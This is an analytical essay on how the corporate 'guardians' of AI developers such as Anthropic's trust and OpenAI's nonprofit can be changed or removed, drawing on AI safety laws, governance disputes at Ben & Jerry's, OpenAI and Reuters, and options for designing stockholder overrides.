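AI safety laws mostly regulate how developers manage the risks of their models. None of the main ones appears to require a company to get a regulator's approval before changing its charter, trust or special shares.

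California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices, and to publish and explain any material changes to it within 30 days. A company that named its guardian or a safety committee in the framework would therefore have to disclose removing that body's role. The attorney general can seek penalties if a company doesn't follow its framework.

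But companies write these frameworks themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI published one to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and Not For Private Gain found it narrower than the company's older safety policy. For example, the older policy makes an internal advisory group responsible for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and the new one leaves this out. If a company doesn't mention its guardian in the framework, SB 53 gives the public little information about changes to the guardian.

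New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to register with the state. Registration may reveal changes in ownership, but it doesn't let officials veto them. Illinois's SB 315 likewise concerns safety practices rather than stockholders' rights.

The EU AI Act lets European regulators demand information about the most capable models and restrict their sale if the risks are too great. A developer that follows the code of practice must tell the EU's AI Office about updates to its safety framework, including who is responsible for managing serious risks. The EU could act against an unsafe model from a company that had removed its guardian, but not against the removal itself.

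In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that abolished the committee might face political criticism, but nobody could use the accord to make it reverse the decision.

### Five changes and the reviewers who could examine them

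The table applies to a listed Delaware PBC with a guardian like Anthropic's. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could also examine changes through their authority over the Foundation.

| Change | Delaware courts | SEC and Nasdaq | Competition and foreign-investment reviewers | AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the trust | Can block it if someone entitled to enforce the trust shows a breach of its terms | Disclosure, if the change is material to investors | Normally none | Disclosure, if the safety framework describes the trust's role |
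| Remove the special share | Can block it if a required vote is missing or a controlling stockholder gains unfairly | Disclosure | Normally none, unless the share passes to a new holder | Same as above |
| Leave PBC status | Can block it if a required vote is missing; a claim under section 367 is untested | Disclosure before the vote | None | No approval needed |
| Add founder stock | Can block it if the process or terms are unfair, as in Cloudflare | Disclosure; after a listing, Nasdaq can threaten to delist the company | Founders may have to notify the competition agencies | No approval needed |
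| Merge with another company | Can block it if a required vote is missing or the deal is unfair | Disclosure before a stockholder vote | Can seek to block it over competition or, with a foreign buyer, national security | No approval needed, but the merged company must still comply |

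## What happened when earlier guardians were tested

Nobody has publicly tried to remove Anthropic's trust, or the OpenAI Foundation under its 2025 agreements, so the best evidence on how guardians respond to pressure comes from older disputes. In most of them, the guardian's formal powers stayed the same, but an owner sold an asset, employees threatened to leave, or the guardian agreed to an exception.

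### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to an independent board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a board of eleven seats, two of them for Unilever's appointees. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked it to. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way it reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed all the staff.

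Unilever expected the arrangement to last. Its chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock", according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. The board says its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open.

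The public conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because he also sold it in the occupied Palestinian territories. The board considered those sales contrary to the company's values. The chief executive also promised that the company would stay in Israel through some other arrangement, and the board publicly objected that it had not approved this. The promise would have been hard to keep, because Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live.

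Fried and Reiter argue that the board acted outside its powers, since the mission priorities listed in 2000 covered matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". The board's side replies that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on military spending, the Gulf War and gay rights before Unilever bought it. The merger agreement allowed the mission's objectives to evolve in a way consistent with its history, which could support either reading.

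Unilever then bypassed the board. In June 2022, six months before the licence expired, it settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Fortune (2022) reported that the directors voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with its two appointees voting against. Unilever answered that it had the right to make the deal, which had already closed.

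The lawsuit ended in a settlement that December. Unilever acknowledged the board's authority, but Zinger kept his rights. Unilever also promised $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to the company's reasonable consent. It later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This is a little too strong, because Zinger was already selling in the territories before the dispute and no longer has the English version of the trademark. But the board did lose its best way to stop him, which was to let the licence expire.

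### How much the dispute cost Unilever

Estimates of Unilever's losses depend heavily on the period they cover. Fried and Reiter estimate that its market value fell by almost $10 billion over a very short period around the announcement. Gioino estimates a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, with the shares down 8% in the first week and more than a fifth after six months.

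Neither figure separates the boycott's effect from the effects of other news. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and rising commodity prices were reducing its expected profit margin. The six-month figure also extends into January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of GSK, a drug company. A better estimate would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies on the days when news about Ben & Jerry's came out.

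State pension funds sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings under laws against boycotting Israel. That was less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion, so the sales themselves can't explain much of the fall. The announcement is more clearly responsible for the lawsuits Unilever faced in two countries, an investigation by Israel's competition authority and criticism from American senators. The boycott clearly hurt Unilever, but the evidence doesn't show that it cost billions of dollars. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

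### The later fight over Ben & Jerry's board

In November 2024 the board sued again. It accused Unilever of blocking statements on Gaza, and later of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump. It also claimed Unilever had wrongly refused donations to groups the chair had chosen, including Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, according to Fortune (2024). Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported. An arbitrator had found Unilever's refusal of an earlier set of donations reasonable.

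Unilever was already separating its ice cream brands from the rest of its business, and it finished doing so in December 2025. Ben & Jerry's became part of the Magnum Ice Cream Company, of which Unilever kept just under 20%. Unilever said it wanted to regain shareholders' confidence. Fried and Reiter suggest that it may also have wanted to escape Ben & Jerry's board, although a company can have many other reasons to sell a business that includes several large brands.

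The merger agreement barred the owner from removing directors unless their colleagues requested it, so Magnum then changed the bylaws on who could serve. It limited directors to nine years, counting years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. By January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had ties to the owner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

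Magnum defends the changes as standard corporate governance that fits the merger agreement, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. Unilever had also cut off funding to the company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, in June 2025, and complained that the trustees had resisted its auditors. The charity's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) replies that Unilever's litigation lawyers had arranged the audit during the lawsuit. Magnum also claimed that a new board would protect the mission for longer. In a post quoted by BakeryandSnacks' *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry’s chair* (2026), Mittal called this "inverted logic" because protecting the mission was the board's purpose.

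Long-serving directors who choose their own successors can become unaccountable, and a term limit is a common remedy. But this one took effect during a lawsuit and removed the director leading it. A limit that counted only future service would have addressed the accountability problem without raising the suspicion that it was meant to remove that director.

In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed most of the case. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that he found the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the charity a right to sue on the company's behalf. He acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and some claims over unpaid money survive.

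A few days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the charity. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). A company spokesperson said the appointments gave it the governance that the merger agreement required.

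Ben & Jerry's still pursues some of its social mission. A spokesperson quoted in Food Processing's *Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New Social Activism* (2026) listed recent campaigns on immigration enforcement, voting rights and authoritarianism, including criticism of the Trump administration. Cohen says the brand now avoids such criticism. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that in October 2026 Cohen and his co-founder Jerry Greenfield were exploring a plan to move the company into employee ownership, but Magnum replied that it was not for sale. The owner may continue to support causes it likes or can tolerate. The board was meant to protect causes the owner opposed, and none of the independent directors who fought over those causes remains.

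### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had much wider powers than Ben & Jerry's board. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and fully controlled the business. OpenAI had also told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. Press reports also described worries that he was selling products too quickly, and the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, as Gioino reported. The jury ruled against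 Musk on 18 May, but the case was about Musk's own claims, so the verdict didn't settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

The board's decision took legal effect at once, but almost everyone the company depended on resisted it. Microsoft, which held 49% of the business and had received only a few minutes' notice, joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

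At first the directors refused to reverse their decision. On 19 November they appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and his colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed their letter and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, since they held equity in a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion, according to Time.

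Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and only D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had removed him. No investor had used a legal power to overrule the board. The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman, so in that sense they lost their nerve.

But refusing might have achieved very little. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a nearly empty company, while Microsoft employed the same people without any guardian. Microsoft did something similar a few months later when it hired most of Inflection's team. OpenAI's directors therefore gave in to a credible threat to bypass them, and their courage may have mattered less than their preparation. They gave staff and investors little explanation, and needed a second interim chief executive within two days.

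Fried and Reiter count this as another case in which guardians harmed their own mission, because Altman kept his job and several researchers who cared most about safety eventually left. That is a fair description of what followed, but it is harder to say that the dismissal made AI less safe, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had not dismissed him. Some of the researchers also continued their work elsewhere, including Jan Leike, who moved to Anthropic in May 2024.

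### The Reuters Founders Share

The news agency Reuters has the longest-running of the three private guardians. In 1941 its newspaper owners adopted principles that required it to remain independent, unbiased and free from control by any single interest or faction. When Reuters listed its stock in 1984, it gave a golden share to a new company run by trustees, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company.

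Reuters' founders share let the trustees enforce a 15% limit on any one holder's stake and veto certain changes to the company's constitution. If someone acquired or tried to acquire 30% or more, the trustees could cast enough votes to pass or defeat any shareholder resolution, according to Finextra. The Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018) credits the trustees' refusal to relax the 15% limit with defeating several early attacks on Reuters' independence, though this is its own account.

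The main test came in 2007, when Thomson, a Canadian information company, proposed to buy Reuters. The New York Sun's *Thomson Wins Approval for $17.6B Takeover of Reuters* reported that the Thomson family would own 53% of the combined group. This was more than three times the limit and hard to reconcile with the principle that no one interest should control Reuters. The trustees could have blocked the deal, but they approved it because they believed the family's assurances and thought the acquisition would make Reuters financially stronger.

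In return, Woodbridge, the family's investment company, promised the trustees that it would use its votes to support the principles. It also promised to transfer its shares only to holders who had made the same commitment, unless the trustees consented otherwise. If Woodbridge's stake falls to 35% or less, the trustees regain their earlier rights. Until then, Woodbridge counts as an approved holder for as long as the family controls it. The trustees can't withdraw that approval, even if they come to distrust the family, but they can still require Woodbridge to vote consistently with the principles.

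The trustees kept some vetoes and later gained others. The articles that Thomson Reuters (2008) filed required the trustees' consent before the company could create shares with voting rights different from those of ordinary shares. The trustees' chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, told The Baron (2013), a website for former Reuters staff, that he would recommend using the golden share to stop any sale of the editorial business. In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business and gave the trustees an express right to approve any sale of the news business. It also arranged a 30-year contract for the data business to pay Reuters for news.

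Reuters therefore changed its protection through the proper channel. The trustees gave up a strict ownership limit in exchange for promises from one owner, and have since gained a clearer veto over the part of the business they care about most. Whether this succeeded depends on how much the original limit mattered. Reuters still operates under its principles, but the family says it admired them before the acquisition, and the trustees' powers have not faced a public test against a majority owner who wanted to abandon the principles.

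### Golden shares held by governments

In June 2025, after a national security review, the US government approved the purchase of US Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel in exchange for a golden share with no economic value. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto acts such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, transferring production abroad, cutting promised investment or closing certain plants. Donald Trump or his designee exercises the veto while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments exercise it afterwards.

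The first known test came within three months. US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the commerce secretary told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company reversed its decision without a formal veto. But US Steel also depends on the government for tariffs and other favours, so it might have given way even without the share.

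European governments kept similar shares in companies they privatised, and the European Court of Justice has struck down many of them for restricting the free movement of capital between countries. In 2002 it ruled against France's share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, because investors had no precise criteria for predicting when the government would withhold its approval. On the same day it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. Belgium could only object to specific decisions that threatened its energy supply, and had to do so by a strict deadline and give reasons that a court could review. In 2003 the court ruled against shares held by Spain and the United Kingdom. The UK's golden share, in the airport operator BAA, was part of the company's own articles.

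One such ruling came in the middle of a dispute over Portugal Telecom. In June 2010 about three-quarters of the votes at a stockholders' meeting supported selling the company's stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile operator, to the Spanish company Telefónica for €7.15 billion. The Portuguese government used its golden share to block the sale. Eight days later the court held that the share was unlawful, and before the end of July Telefónica had agreed to buy the stake for €7.5 billion. The veto delayed the deal by a month and probably helped to raise the price. Portugal gave up its special rights the following year.

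These rulings restrict what governments may do, so they don't directly threaten a golden share held by a private trust. But they show that an outside court can take away a guardian's power even when the company and the guardian both want to keep it. The Belgian case also offers a useful model for any guardian's veto, which should cover defined subjects, have a deadline and require written reasons.

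In China, state-backed investors have bought stakes of about 1% in important units of technology companies, often with the right to appoint a director. One investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, along with one of its three board seats, and others have taken stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba. The agreements behind these stakes are mostly secret, and no open dispute has tested them. The state already has so much regulatory power over the companies that outsiders cannot tell what the shares add.

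### Amendment, bypass and retreat

| Guardian | Who could release or weaken its powers | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's board | The parties to the 2000 agreements; the owner also claims the right to set eligibility rules | The owner bypassed it in 2022, then changed who could serve |
| OpenAI nonprofit's board | Its own directors | It retreated when staff threatened to leave |
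| Reuters trustees | The trustees, by giving their consent | They approved an exception in return for promises |
| US government at US Steel | The government | The company gave way before a formal veto |
| Portuguese state at Portugal Telecom | The government, but a court could strike the share down | The court ruled it unlawful |
| Chinese state investors | Probably the investor and the company, under unpublished terms | No public test |

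The Reuters case is the only clear example of a formal change that the guardian accepted. Unilever's transfer to Zinger bypassed the board, whose powers over the brand stayed the same but no longer covered the Israeli business. Magnum's bylaw changes are harder to classify because they formally changed the rules but produced a result that the merger agreement appeared to forbid. No court has decided whether they were lawful.

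The guardians also differed in what they could do when somebody ignored them. Castel's ruling left Ben & Jerry's directors with responsibilities they had no right to enforce on the company's behalf. OpenAI's directors had every legal power they needed but depended on employees who could quit. The US government can use courts, regulators and trade policy to back its share, which may explain why US Steel gave way so quickly. An AI developer's trustees have none of these, and their position is closer to that of the first two boards.

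Fried and Reiter use the failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI to argue that guardians are dangerous for investors unless investors can remove them. They count only three companies, including Anthropic, with guardians who could override investors to protect a mission sharply at odds with profit. Their count leaves out Reuters, whose trustees could override any investor who tried to take control. It also leaves out companies such as Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation has aims that mostly match investors' interests, and Patagonia, which has no outside investors. Each exclusion has a reason, but with so few companies, adding even one that did well would noticeably change the failure rate.

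The count of successes and failures also depends on when it is made. In 2020 Ben & Jerry's would have looked like a success, after twenty years without a public fight. A sample of well-known cases will also contain too many failures, because disputes attract reporters and lawyers, while a guardian that quietly changes managers' minds may leave no public record.

These cases can't establish how often guardians fail, but one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. An owner can sell or license away what a veto covers, and staff can defeat a board that has full legal control. Anyone designing a new guardian should plan for both, even if they are rare. But stockholders didn't vote a guardian out in any of these cases, so the cases provide almost no evidence about how a failsafe like Anthropic's would work in practice.

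## Choosing how hard the structure should be to change

The central choice in setting up a guardian is whether to include an override, a vote that can remove or weaken the guardian without its consent. Founders face this question when they draft the charter, investors when they consider buying the stock, and legislators when they consider regulating changes to guardians. The failsafe Anthropic described in 2023 was an override held by stockholders.

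### The argument for an override

Fried and Reiter make the fullest case for an override, which they call a "kill switch". They start from the fact that guardians who choose their own successors, unlike ordinary directors, answer to nobody, and they call such guardians "agents without principals". Bonuses can't reward these guardians for benefiting humanity either, because nobody can measure that reliably.

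Critics usually expect the guardians of a company's mission to do too little, because the company needs its investors, business partners, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much, and that one bad decision can hurt both investors and the mission. They count the Ben & Jerry's boycott and the dismissal of Sam Altman as examples of guardians doing too much.

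Fried and Reiter's next premise is that a founder can choose the first guardians carefully but can't know who will hold the posts in twenty years or what they will care about. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors came from its old board, and they doubt that anyone in 2000 imagined those directors' successors fighting Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Fried told Gioino that a governance arrangement has to work even with successors who are "not as congenial" as the present members. This is hard to dispute, but it applies to an override too, because shares in a listed company change hands much faster than trustees' seats do.

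The last premise is that the threat of removal restrains guardians. Trustees who want to keep their posts will avoid anything that a large majority of stockholders strongly opposes, so stockholders should seldom need to vote. Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use the override when humanity is really at risk, because most investors would not oppose the guardian then and the others might fear public criticism or government intervention. They expect a vote mainly when the guardian's directors seem unreasonable and few outsiders would object to their removal.

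Fried and Reiter concede that an override also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors can't remove. Their argument is therefore strongest as advice to investors. A legislator has to consider everyone else too, and so needs further reasons to want an override.

There is also little evidence that the threat works. When Fried and Reiter wrote, Anthropic had not had a public crisis, and they list several possible reasons for this, including the company's youth and the particular people in charge. They admit they don't know which reason is right, yet they are confident that the override makes a crisis much less likely. Their inference from the trustees' incentives is reasonable, but nobody has tested it. Fried suggested to Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked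 for 10 or 15 years.

### When investors would want to use it

The main argument against an override is that a guardian matters most when caution is expensive, which is also when investors have the strongest reason to remove it. Stockholders might well organise a vote over a long delay to the company's best model, but few would over a short delay to a minor product.

Fried and Reiter's reply assumes that investors can recognise a real danger. The evidence will often be ambiguous, for example a test suggesting that a model might help criminals, while the lost revenue will be obvious in the next quarterly results. Investors also bear only part of the harm. Suppose that releasing a model would earn them $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release does more harm than good unless customers gain a great deal from it. If investors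 would bear a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and a lower share price, their expected loss is only $0.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion they would earn. Even investors who understood the risk could therefore vote to remove a guardian that blocked the release.

The override can weaken a guardian even if no vote is held. If investors really dislike what guardians are planning, Fried told Gioino, "I expect the guardians will back off". He meant this as an argument for the override, but investors may dislike a necessary delay as much as a foolish one. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a guardian had no objections or was afraid to raise them.

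*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article that predates Fried and Reiter's paper, draws almost the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It argues that the danger came from a parent company with different motives and nobody to check it, and that the law should give such parents something like a fiduciary duty towards the benefit corporations they own. Each reading explains part of the dispute, since the directors imposed costs that Unilever couldn't easily prevent, and Unilever got around powers it had promised to respect.

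Unilever had no override, but that didn't protect the board. An owner who can't remove a guardian openly has more reason to sell the asset or rewrite the eligibility rules, and neither requires a supermajority. An override that is hard to use might therefore protect a guardian better than no override, provided the drafters also block those other routes.

### Whether to treat the guardian as an experiment

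Anthropic's own case for flexibility is that nobody had tried such a trust before. Morley and colleagues called the trust a "modest experiment" and said it had to balance flexibility with commitment. An irrevocable structure preserves its designers' initial mistakes. If Anthropic's first plan, the 2021 committee, had been irrevocable, the company could not have replaced it, as it soon did.

But most mistakes don't require an override. If the guardian agrees that a rule works badly, it and the stockholders can change the rule together. An override is useful only when the guardian refuses, can't act, or is itself the problem. The experiment argument is a good reason to allow amendments by agreement, but a weaker reason to let stockholders remove the guardian on their own.

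An experiment also needs a way to tell whether it has failed. Morley and colleagues don't offer one, so whoever has enough votes can decide. Founders could instead define failure in advance. For instance, the trust agreement could make removal easier if a majority of the trustees' seats stayed empty for six months or a court found that the trustees had broken the agreement, but not merely because the guardian was expensive.

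### Giving the override to founders and employees

If thezvi is right about the October filing, Anthropic's founders and employees can now overrule the trust by acting together. The exact rule is unconfirmed, but it is worth asking whether the idea satisfies either side, because other companies may copy it.

This arrangement does little for investors. Fried and Reiter valued the restraint that came from investors' power to dismiss a guardian that harmed them, but here investors would need the founders' help to do so. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that founders willing to give up returns could make the override harder to use, but they expected later fundraising or a listing to reduce the founders' share of the votes. The listing instead gave the founders a majority of the general vote.

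New public investors can't remove the guardian by themselves, which gives some protection against pressure for profit. But the founders may want to remove it because it oversees the company they run. Fried and Reiter also cite scholars who argue that a valuable founder can prevent a company from focusing on safety, and that employees with stock will care more about profit than the mission. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive. thezvi thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing may understate the founders' commitment because a prospectus is partly a sales document, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on the founders.

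An override for founders and employees therefore suits someone who puts more trust in them than in either the investors or the trustees, but someone who trusts the founders that much has less need for a guardian.

### How large the vote should be and who should take part

A high voting threshold protects a guardian from being removed in a moment of anger or by a few large investors, but it also lets a small minority keep a bad guardian in place. If removal takes 85% of the votes, holders of just over 15% can block it, and they may be the managers the guardian has treated gently.

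Who may vote on removing the guardian can matter as much as the percentage required. If founders' votes count, a founder who is chief executive can help remove a guardian that is considering replacing them. Excluding founders' votes makes it easier for outside investors to remove the guardian. One answer is to require two approvals, such as 75% of all votes and a majority of the votes not held by founders or managers. The founders then can't remove the guardian without outside support, and outside investors still need a very large majority.

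Requiring separate votes by investors, founders and employees would make the structure even harder to change, because any one group could block a change. But the groups themselves can change or disappear. Anthropic's earlier threshold, for example, depended partly on holders of preferred stock, a class that disappeared when the company listed. Drafters should therefore specify what replaces each group if it ceases to exist.

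### Requiring the guardian's consent

Requiring the guardian's consent for any change to its powers gives the strongest protection against investors. It also protects a guardian that is incompetent or has drifted from the mission, and it causes deadlock if the guardian has too few members left to give a valid answer. A trust agreement can deal with deadlock by naming someone to fill the empty seats after a deadline.

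Requiring the guardian's consent doesn't help when the guardian is willing to give up its power, as the OpenAI Foundation's board could. A drafter who worries about this should also require someone else's consent.

A middle course is to protect the mission and the trust more strongly than the individual trustees. Changing the mission or ending the trust would need the guardian's consent, while a large stockholder majority could replace individual trustees from a list drawn up by an independent body. Stockholders could then remove a bad trustee without choosing a compliant successor. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the independent body, and investors would have a reason to try to influence it.

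### Waiting periods and publication

A waiting period delays a guardian's removal for a fixed time after the vote. Meanwhile, the guardian can publish its evidence, opponents can go to court, and stockholders can reconsider. Anthropic has already accepted a long wait for another special share, Class F. According to Libnanews, once the number of eligible founders has been too low for 90 days, another 450 days must pass before the company takes back Class F without payment.

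A waiting period leaves a guardian in office even if it is doing real damage. Staff may not wait that long. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 was over within five days. A guardian that knows it is leaving may also do something drastic, such as replacing all the senior managers. During the wait, the rules could stop the company from releasing a model the guardian has blocked, and stop the guardian from dismissing executives without court approval.

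Publication has much smaller drawbacks. The company could publish the trust agreement and the exact threshold for removing the guardian, along with every proposed change and the reasons for it before anyone votes. Publishing the threshold would tell hostile investors how many votes they need, but large investors can often find this out anyway. The company could redact any security details or personal information the terms may contain. An independent auditor could read the full text and confirm that the redactions don't hide another way to remove the guardian.

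Publishing formal proposals won't reveal private threats. If a large investor threatens a trustee with a removal vote unless they give way, there may be no document to publish. Trustees could record such threats and disclose them once a year, though a frightened trustee might leave some out.

### Giving an outsider the right to sue

Rules about votes and notice only help if somebody can enforce them. A court found that Ben & Jerry's independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf, and a trustee facing removal may be unable to afford a lawsuit or unwilling to bring one. The founders of a purpose trust could therefore give a university or a charity the right to enforce the trust.

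An outsider might sue for publicity or because a competitor encouraged it to. Founders can limit this risk by allowing claims only about procedure, such as whether a vote reached the threshold or the company gave the required notice. The outsider then couldn't ask a judge to decide whether a model was safe. The outsider would also need a budget that the company can't cut, because a company in a dispute has a strong incentive to stop paying the other side's lawyers.

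### Expiry dates

An expiry date can apply to the guardian's powers or to the stockholders' override. If the guardian's powers lapse after ten years unless stockholders renew them, a failed design ends without a dispute, but investors who dislike a good design can let it expire. If the override lapses instead, stockholders have a trial period in which to remove a bad guardian, after which the guardian is permanent. This takes Anthropic's idea of a rising threshold to its limit. But serious faults can appear late, as they did at Ben & Jerry's after two decades.

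A regular review is a compromise. For example, stockholders could vote on the guardian every five years, and it would continue unless a supermajority opposed it. The rules need to specify what happens if nobody holds the review. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, provides for a review at least once a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the framework was 17 months old and still didn't reflect the company's restructuring. OpenAI may have reviewed it without changing it, but outsiders can't easily check that if the company publishes nothing about the review.

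### Approval by a court, attorney general or AI regulator

If removing a guardian requires outside approval, the people who profit from the removal cannot decide it alone. A judge is independent and experienced in deciding whether people followed the rules, but may struggle to assess the danger of an AI model. Attorneys general have more experience protecting a charitable mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the means or the political influence to protect the public effectively.

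An AI regulator could hire people who understand the safety tests. But the main AI laws don't give any regulator the power to approve changes to the structure, so a legislature would have to create it. The regulator might also face political pressure. A government that wanted to use a model could approve the removal of a guardian that was holding the model back.

Requiring official approval to remove a guardian could also discourage founders from creating one, since the easiest way to avoid the rule is to have no guardian. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start companies, did not adopt a guardian. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to adopt one voluntarily without an override, and they argue that guardians at one or two companies achieve little because rivals will take the opportunities those companies give up. A legislator who agrees would have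 to require guardians across the industry or rely on safety rules that apply to every developer.

### One dispute under three designs

Consider again the invented company with 100 million votes, of which founders have 20 million, staff 15 million and outside investors 65 million. Its guardian elects most of the directors. The board delays a new model for six months because inconclusive tests suggest it could help inexperienced criminals attack hospitals' computer systems. A competitor plans to release a similar model in three months. The investors and staff, with 80% of the votes, want to remove the guardian, but the founders want to keep it. Assume the company cannot get around the rules.

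| Rule for removal | Result of the vote | Effect on the six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% | Fails by 5 million votes | Runs in full |
| At least 75%, effective after twelve months | Passes with 5 million votes to spare | Runs in full, and the guardian leaves six months after it ends |
| Outside approval only | Does not decide the matter | Continues unless the reviewer approves removal before it ends |

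Under the 85% rule, the founders decide the outcome. This works well if the guardian is right about the model and the founders can withstand the pressure. But investors need only a quarter of the founders' votes, which they might get by winning over one or two founders. They could also try to dilute the founders' votes. If the company sold just over 33 million new votes to investors who favoured removal, those in favour would reach 85% without any founder's support. The guardian's directors could block the sale, unless the company badly needed the money. If the guardian is wrong, the founders can keep it in office indefinitely against everyone else's wishes.

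With the 75% rule and a twelve-month wait, the vote to remove the guardian passes but can't speed up this release. Stockholders who only want the model on sale sooner have little reason to support removal, while those who have lost confidence in the guardian still do. If criminals use the competitor's model against hospitals during the wait, some stockholders may change their minds, and a rule requiring a second vote after twelve months would let them act on that. Removal would then fail if holders of more than 5 million votes had switched sides. If the competitor's model caused no harm, stockholders would probably vote for removal again.

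This rule still puts pressure on the guardian, because the directors know that a costly delay could end its power. It also doesn't protect a delay longer than the wait. If the model needed eighteen months of work, stockholders could remove the guardian after twelve and release the model without the last six months of testing.

When only an outside reviewer can approve removal, the result depends on the legal standard. A court that can remove guardians only for misconduct would probably leave this one in place, even if the test results later proved misleading, because a cautious decision based on real test results is not misconduct. A regulator that asks whether removal would endanger the public could examine the model itself. It might refuse, or it might find the fear unfounded and approve removal within weeks, which would end the delay sooner than either of the other rules would.

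For this dispute, the 75% rule with a wait and a second vote seems the best of the three. It protects the guardian's decision while people are angriest about it, but doesn't guarantee the guardian's position forever. A founder who adopts this rule should make the wait longer than the longest delay the guardian is likely to need.
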